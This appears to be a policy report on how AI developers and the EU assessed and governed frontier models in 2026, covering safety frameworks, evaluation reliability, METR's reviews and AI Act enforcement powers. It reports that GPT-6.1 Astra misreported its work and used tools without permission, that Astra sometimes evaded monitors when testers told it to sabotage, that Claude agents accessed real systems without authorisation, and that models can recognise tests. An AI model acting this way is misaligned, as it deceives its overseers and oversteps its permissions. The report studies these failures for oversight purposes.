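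OpenAI's main safeguard against misuse was to train Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests where people or programs tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the share Astra did not refuse, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, looks for abuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

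OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations immediate access to GPT-6 Astra and planned to extend it to ChatGPT subscribers within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could ask for defensive help, such as a security review of their code, but that OpenAI had blocked advanced tasks such as writing exploits. Trusted users in its Daybreak programme would get wider access later.

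OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for a customer. If the monitor detects possible unauthorised behaviour, it pauses the task in ChatGPT so the user can review it, or stops the task if the customer is using the developer interface. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. The framework does not specify how much evasion would be unacceptable.

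### GPT-6.1 Astra, withdrawn before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

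Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it tended to continue with a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which Ray (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

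OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for deception, so none required this decision. The framework may have influenced it indirectly, because OpenAI counts good alignment among the safeguards needed for a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's hacking abilities. The company does not appear to have published the standard that Astra failed, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell or whether a later model met the same standard.

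The timing of the announcement may have helped OpenAI politically. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing is not a reason to doubt the test results, and abandoning a more capable model is a large sacrifice to make for good publicity. The decision is still the clearest public example of a leading company giving up a product because of safety tests.

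Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra slowed OpenAI only briefly. The company published a system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the decision.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, while Sol stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

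The company released the models on 17 November to subscribers, including those on the Plus plan, and to developers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives Sol's price as $2 per million input tokens and describes the model as built for everyday use. In less than eleven weeks, OpenAI had extended its Critical rating, which it reserves for unprecedented dangers, from its most advanced model to a cheap general assistant. The release is consistent with the framework, which permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. But as more people use such models, the safeguards have to withstand many more attempts to get past them.

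In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute found that both models, with their safeguards off, could break into its hardest simulated company network, and said this supported the Critical rating. The test confirms OpenAI's judgement of what the models can do, but it did not measure how well the safeguards work in the versions on sale.

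### How the frameworks changed

Companies also rewrote their frameworks while applying them. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now promises to delay only in situations that depend on how advanced or careful its competitors are.

Anthropic said that a pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not reach the highest levels of security without outside help. These are serious reasons, but Anthropic could have foreseen most of them when it made the promise in 2023. There is no public case in which the promise forced Anthropic to stop, so it removed the promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

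The same policy increased what Anthropic has to disclose. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements in response to a competitor, though OpenAI does not appear to have done so. In August 2026 it tightened its internal practice by monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

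OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework in May as the foundation of its approach, but the framework does not yet contain these newer rules. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, it could abandon some of its strictest practices without changing the framework.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision mostly tightened its framework, with earlier warning levels and a higher security standard for misuse. The companies' revisions gave them more to monitor and report, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's also gave those two companies more freedom to continue when competitors do.

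### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral commitment. The signatories include computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

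Anthropic argues that it can do more for safety as one of the leading developers than by leaving the field to companies that care less about it. On this view, warning about a technology while building it is not hypocritical, because others would build it anyway. Anthropic can also point out that it restricted Mythos Preview when its policy did not require this, and that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

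The critics are right that this argument has no obvious limit. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it to justify almost any step, as long as it stays slightly more careful. But the statement does not show that Anthropic is less safe than other companies, several of which never promised to stop. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their agreement about Anthropic does not mean they agree on what it should do instead.

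### Do voluntary promises hold under competition?

Anthropic's argument depends on what happens to demand when a careful company waits. Suppose the careful company's new model would add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a less careful rival's would add 1 point. The risk from each model grows in proportion to its use.

Both models on sale: 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 points

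The careful company waits, and use of the rival's model grows by 30%: 1.0 × 1.3 = 1.3 points

The careful company waits, and use of the rival's model doubles: 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 points

In this invented example, waiting reduces the risk unless use of the rival's model grows by more than 60%. The calculation leaves out the money and researchers that the rival might gain, which would strengthen Anthropic's case if the pause were long. It also leaves out the possibility that the rival would slow down too.

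The Astra case suggests that a company can delay a release briefly without losing many customers. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning. A week later, demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). This is weak evidence about a year-long pause, which would give customers time to move their work elsewhere.

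OpenAI's pause in training did not lead its closest rival, Anthropic, to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI disclosed the pause, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to appear responsible and to keep releasing products. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Competition for staff can therefore push a company towards caution, despite the opposing pressure from competition for customers.

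OpenAI has since asked for common rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, although Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI also supports international standards for when to slow or stop development, and has said it will work on voluntary industry standards even without government support. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the first check.

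The public record supports limited confidence in voluntary promises. Companies have added filters, restricted access and delayed releases by weeks, sometimes before they were certain that a model had reached a threshold. They did so most readily when the safeguards were ready or could be ready soon. None of these cases required a company to fall behind the leading developers for long, and Anthropic withdrew the promise most likely to require that.

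The record is also incomplete, which could make companies look better or worse than they are. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until the Wall Street Journal reported it. A company that quietly abandons a training run, or decides never to start one, may leave no public trace, so the known cases probably understate how often developers hold back. But outsiders are just as unlikely to learn of a model that some staff thought had crossed the threshold but management did not. Measuring how often companies keep their promises would require the test results and release decisions for every advanced model they trained, including those they never announced.

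## How reliable the assessments are

OpenAI's decisions to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical and then release it both depended on tests of what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked. Company frameworks and the Code of Practice also rely on such tests, so a mistake in a test can lead to the wrong safeguards.

### What a test can establish

In a test of ability, a model attempts a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and the testers count how many it completes. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but failing may mean either that it doesn't or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers call getting a model's best performance "elicitation", and they can rarely be sure they have achieved it.

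The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A tester who runs the task once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. The tester therefore has to judge how many attempts an attacker would have the patience and money to make.

Tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second such report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated test cannot show that a model is below a threshold. Harder tests exist, but they may soon saturate too. In MirrorCode, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and METR (2026) reports that current agents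 can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based partly on a collection of tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of HCAST's tasks (about 34%) have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. It is unclear how many of the 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used. Having seen the solutions inflates scores, while weak elicitation lowers them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

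Tern's risk tiers are based on the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators warned that many people overstate its precision, and that it does not measure how long a model can work alone. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals about three and a half months of progress. That is accurate enough for a forecast, but not for deciding whether a particular model has passed a time horizon of 40 hours.

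### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

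Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, although recognition does not prove that the model changes its behaviour. In March, METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. METR (2025) had earlier raised the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

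A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. These cases show that a test can itself cause harm, though not how the models would have acted if they had known the targets were real.

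Anthropic first looked for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an AI model reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but a developer's account of its own record depends on how thoroughly it has searched.

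### The same request in different words

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety scores depend on how testers present a request. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), grouped them under the Code of Practice's four required risks and gave them to 18 models. They altered each item by rewording it, changing its tone, framing it differently or asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also used another AI model to place each item in a realistic work setting, with a role for the tested model, background documents and pressure to complete the task.

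A higher score on the Systemic Risk Index means safer behaviour. The average score combines the reworded items and the work settings. The worst-case score uses only the lowest score a model received on each item. Both exclude the original wording because models may have seen it in training.

| Model | Original wording | Altered wording | Work setting | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
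| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Rewording the items changed each model's average score by less than 4 points. The invented work settings had a much larger effect. Eleven of the 18 models scored lower in them than on the original items, DeepSeek V4 Pro by more than 20 points, and seven scored higher. Some of these settings make the harmful purpose very obvious, which may have helped the more careful models to refuse.

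An average score can stay stable while many individual answers change. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. If 100 answers out of 1,000 become less safe and 90 become safer, the average moves by one point, although 19% of the answers have changed. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same average in the index, but their worst-case scores are more than 14 points apart.

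Worst-case scores across all 18 models were 14 to 37 points below the averages. Some of that gap would appear even if wording made no difference, because a model that gave safe answers 90% of the time at random would answer all five versions of a request safely only 59% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying can exploit either sensitivity to tone or random inconsistency, but a developer needs to know which is present because they require different remedies.

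Rewording the requests also sometimes changed the harm they tested. A human reviewer compared 96 reworded requests with the originals and found that 83% tested the same harm. For manipulation, only half did, so those scores may partly measure something else. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. Readers may overlook this, since only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what the scores do not represent.

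Users of the dashboard can choose how much a model's general capability counts against it:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight the user gives to capability. A capable model might have s = 88 and c = 60, and a weaker one s = 70 and c = 20. If w is 0, the capable model ranks higher, with 88 to the weaker model's 70. If w is 0.5, the weaker model ranks higher, with about 75 to 59. The data don't determine which weight is right. Both rankings are defensible, because a very capable model that rarely misbehaves could still do more damage than a weak one that often misbehaves.

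### From a test score to an estimate of harm

To work out how likely a capability is to cause harm, an assessor has to estimate things that no test of the model can measure. For cyberattacks, these might include how many criminals will attempt one, how many will use this model, how many will get past its safeguards, how often an attack will succeed only because of its help, and how much damage each attack will do.

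Multiplying these five factors gives a numerical risk estimate. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that each factor is between a third of the best guess and three times it. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the product runs from about a twelfth of the estimate to 12 times it. For an estimate of four extra attacks a year, that is a range from about one every three years to 47 a year. If the errors are related, for instance because the assessor underestimated criminals generally, the range is wider.

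Such an estimate can still be useful because the assessor has to state each assumption, and a critic can then see which one matters most and look for better evidence. The estimate becomes misleading when the company reports only the figure of four. With evidence of this quality, an assessor could hardly tell a model that meets a limit of five attacks a year from one that exceeds it several times over, even though the limit looks precise.

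Uncertainty about safeguards also makes risk assessments less reliable. The same blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months. Any risk estimate from that period that assumed the classifiers had complete coverage would have been too low.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

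Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* in August 2026. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. The report sets out eight claims behind that rating.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
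| Models have strong abilities that they hide | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment in all of a model's behaviour that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| Harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
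| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from misalignment in all of a model's behaviour that Anthropic has missed | Somewhat likely |
| The analysis covers the important threats | Sufficient |
| Somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned | Low risk |

The third claim is probably the most important, because Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against this kind of misalignment. It supports the claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their alignment. These four pieces of moderate evidence are not fully independent, so they make a weaker case together than independent ones can. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, both the current results and much of the reassuring experience with earlier models are less reliable. Anthropic lists as one of the report's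 limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A hypothetical example shows how much a risk estimate depends on reliable tests. If the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 2% and safeguards would contain it 60% of the time, the chance that it exists and escapes them is 0.8%. If the tests are unreliable and the first figure should be 10%, the chance with the same safeguards is 4%, and few people would call both risks low.

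Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

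METR agreed because the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. That reason will stop applying as models improve. It also depends on tests of ability, and therefore on Anthropic's first claim, that models are not hiding much of what they can do. If METR had agreed because the safeguards were strong, its conclusion might have applied to the next model too. Instead, Anthropic needs better evidence each time it builds a more capable model.

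METR objected both to the lack of certainty in Anthropic's report and to its method, which would probably give the answer "low" whether or not the risk was low, and so provides little support for that answer. Anthropic could reply, largely correctly, that a reviewer could criticise any honest report for lacking certainty, because no developer can rule out hidden misalignment. The company also deserves credit for publishing an argument detailed enough to criticise.

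### Close to a threshold

Weak evidence matters less when a model is far from a threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

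Anthropic's research threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has reached double its normal rate, and by the summer of 2026 estimates were close to that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI's effect on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

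If the figure of 1.97 were off by only 10%, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic therefore had considerable freedom to decide whether its threshold applied without misstating any measurement.

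### Scoring the frameworks

Some researchers assess companies' safety frameworks rather than their models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The criteria cover governance and how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified when they would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

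A common set of criteria makes omissions easy to find. The 52% figure is especially useful because it suggests that the weaker companies could improve considerably by copying the others, but that even the strongest have not solved some basic problems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so their scores do not apply to the current versions.

The scoring is also limited because it credits what a company writes, regardless of what it does. The decisions to restrict Mythos Preview and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned no credit because they went beyond the companies' written thresholds. The percentages depend on the weight of each criterion, and a company could raise its score by publishing a numerical limit it cannot measure. A low score is therefore better evidence that a company's commitments have gaps than that its products are dangerous.

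The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices and governance. Its summer 2026 edition used evidence collected up to 3 June, so it does not cover OpenAI's first Critical rating or Anthropic's August report. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral grader, but readers can check its evidence and disagree with its grades.

A developer can look very different depending on whether assessors compare documents or models. Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, yet Emmerson and colleagues gave Mistral the lowest score of the nine developers in their index. Signing the Code commits a company to a process for its most capable models, which is little evidence of how each of its models responds to a harmful request today.

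### Why aviation and nuclear power can use numbers

Aviation engineers did not establish the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. They divide the aircraft into functions, decide how serious the failure of each would be and build in backups. Suppose a flight control computer fails once in 1,000 hours and the aircraft has three, any one of which is enough. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is:

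0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

If a system has three computers, engineers can test whether one fails every 1,000 hours. They then have to show that a single cause, such as a fault in shared software, is unlikely to disable all three. Nuclear engineers do something similar with pumps, valves and power supplies, using failure records from many plants. They normally treat sabotage as a separate security problem, because attackers do not act at random.

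General-purpose AI meets few of the conditions these calculations require. Developers cannot divide a model into parts with known failure rates, and its uses have no fixed limits. Copies of the same model cannot serve as independent backups, because a prompt that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. Developers also replace models too quickly to build up long records, and many of the most serious risks involve people trying to make the safeguards fail.

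A component can meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster if the specification is wrong, so even aviation's numbers cover less than they seem to. Levy and Perl cite a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. That claim doesn't cover the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software that worked as its designers had specified pushed each aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor.

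### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl want to apply aviation's approach to AI without examining the model's internal workings. Their main example is a car's automatic braking system. A tester would take a picture of a pedestrian, make many slightly altered copies with glare or noise, and record the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer for each copy. The tester would use the pattern in those figures to estimate how often an alteration causes an error. The tester would then repeat this for many pictures, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

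The researchers tested the method on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where exact calculation is possible, and report that its estimates were within 1% of the true figures. It took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. Language models are harder to assess. When the researchers changed single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the figures often did not follow the bell curve that the method relies on. One estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true 94.61%, but there is no formal guarantee without the bell curve.

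They propose the aviation limit of one in a billion for the braking system, and suggest calculating the number of samples in advance with Hoeffding's inequality:

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

In this formula, α is the accepted chance that the result is wrong and t is the margin of error. For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the tester needs about 23,000 pictures. For a margin of one in a billion, the tester needs about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, which would take a computer about 73 million years to check at 1,000 pictures a second.

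More efficient statistics would reduce this number, but a regulator could not realistically certify by sampling alone that a failure is this rare. The method suits errors common enough to count. For example, a regulator could use it to check whether a CV-scoring tool's results change when an applicant uses a different font.

### Safety cases and safety margins

A safety case is better suited to rare harms, because a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in one argument. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Outsiders can test such an argument claim by claim, which is how METR identified the problems with test awareness and the staff survey.

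Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for this. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models more aligned or only better at alignment tests. She also considers companies' claims too imprecise to confirm or disprove. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence about important questions and publish as much of it as possible.

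Cotra is probably right to put evidence first, since a well-organised argument cannot make up for missing evidence. But the two approaches are compatible. METR found it easier to identify the missing evidence because Anthropic had written down what it was trying to prove.

Safety margins, which the Code of Practice requires, are a simpler remedy, and they work well for errors of a known size. The invented provider of Tern allowed a margin of 15 percentage points on a test of 50 hacking tasks. With so few tasks and a score of 42%, chance alone could produce an error of about 14 points in either direction. That would take up nearly the whole margin, leaving little to cover poor elicitation or improvements after release. The provider could reduce the error from chance by running more tasks, but it has no comparable way to calculate how much ability its testers failed to find.

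### Whether a rough assessment is better than none

People usually defend imperfect assessments by pointing out that the alternative is to release models untested. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches six of the 10 but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones. Of the 85 models that pass, four are dangerous. The test misses 40% of the dangerous models, but it still cuts their share of released models from 10% to 4.7%.

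That benefit depends on how people use the result. If a company offers a model to three times as many users because it passed the test, but keeps the same safeguards, the total harm could be greater than if nobody had tested it. A developer that treats a pass as proof of safety may be worse off than one that knows it doesn't know how safe its model is and proceeds carefully.

A biased test can still help developers compare models. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not need to know the exact probability of harm to see that as a reason to stop. Developers can use such comparisons to find out that a model has become worse before customers notice, but they cannot use them to show that either model is safe.

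A dangerous test result is usually a good reason to require more protection, because a model that has broken into a test network is capable of doing so. Reassuring results are a much weaker reason to require less. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. A rule that requires safeguards only after a model is proven to have crossed a threshold relies most on reassuring results, the least reliable part of the assessment.

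## Who checks the assessments and what the law can do

METR could point out weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report, but it had no power to make Anthropic correct them. The European Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026. It exercises them mainly through the AI Office, and they cover every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

### What the AI Office can do

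The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documents that a provider must keep anyway, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must set a deadline and state the possible fines for an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do so, after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Under procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's parameters and the computers that run the model, and for every kind of access that the provider's own employees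 have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. This is useful because a company that knew the test questions could train its next model to answer them well.

The European Commission can require a provider to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or have it recalled. *Article 93* of the AI Act calls these demands "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine, so in effect they are orders. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding.

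Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a safeguard against a systemic risk but, a little oddly, not before it can order the model's withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". If the AI Office wanted Tern's invented provider to block more requests for help with hacking, it would have to evaluate Tern before ordering a better filter, but on paper it could take Tern off the market without an evaluation. A court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway, so in practice most serious cases are likely to need an evaluation.

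In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. This power appears in the procedural rules but not in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, so a company might challenge its legal basis.

As a final step, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, withholds or misstates information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission must first give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary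 findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to provide Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its new powers began.

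The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to be ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

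In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The following month, the Commission sent both companies further questions (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI has acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra.

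As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, an order or a fine under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator that has to gather evidence first, and a badly prepared case could fail in court. But new models now appear every few weeks, so a year-long investigation would probably end with findings about a model its provider had already replaced.

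Critics want the Commission to move faster. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, as saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, thinks the first three to six months will set the tone for years. She said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

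Limited staffing is one reason for the AI Office to concentrate its efforts. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Those two teams have about two people for each company that received a request in August, and they also have other work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but Soares notes that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, treated them as settled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

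The AI Office also gets help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. These channels may be as valuable as the formal powers, because an employee who knows that a company left out a bad test result can tell the AI Office what to ask for.

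### The complaint about self-declarations

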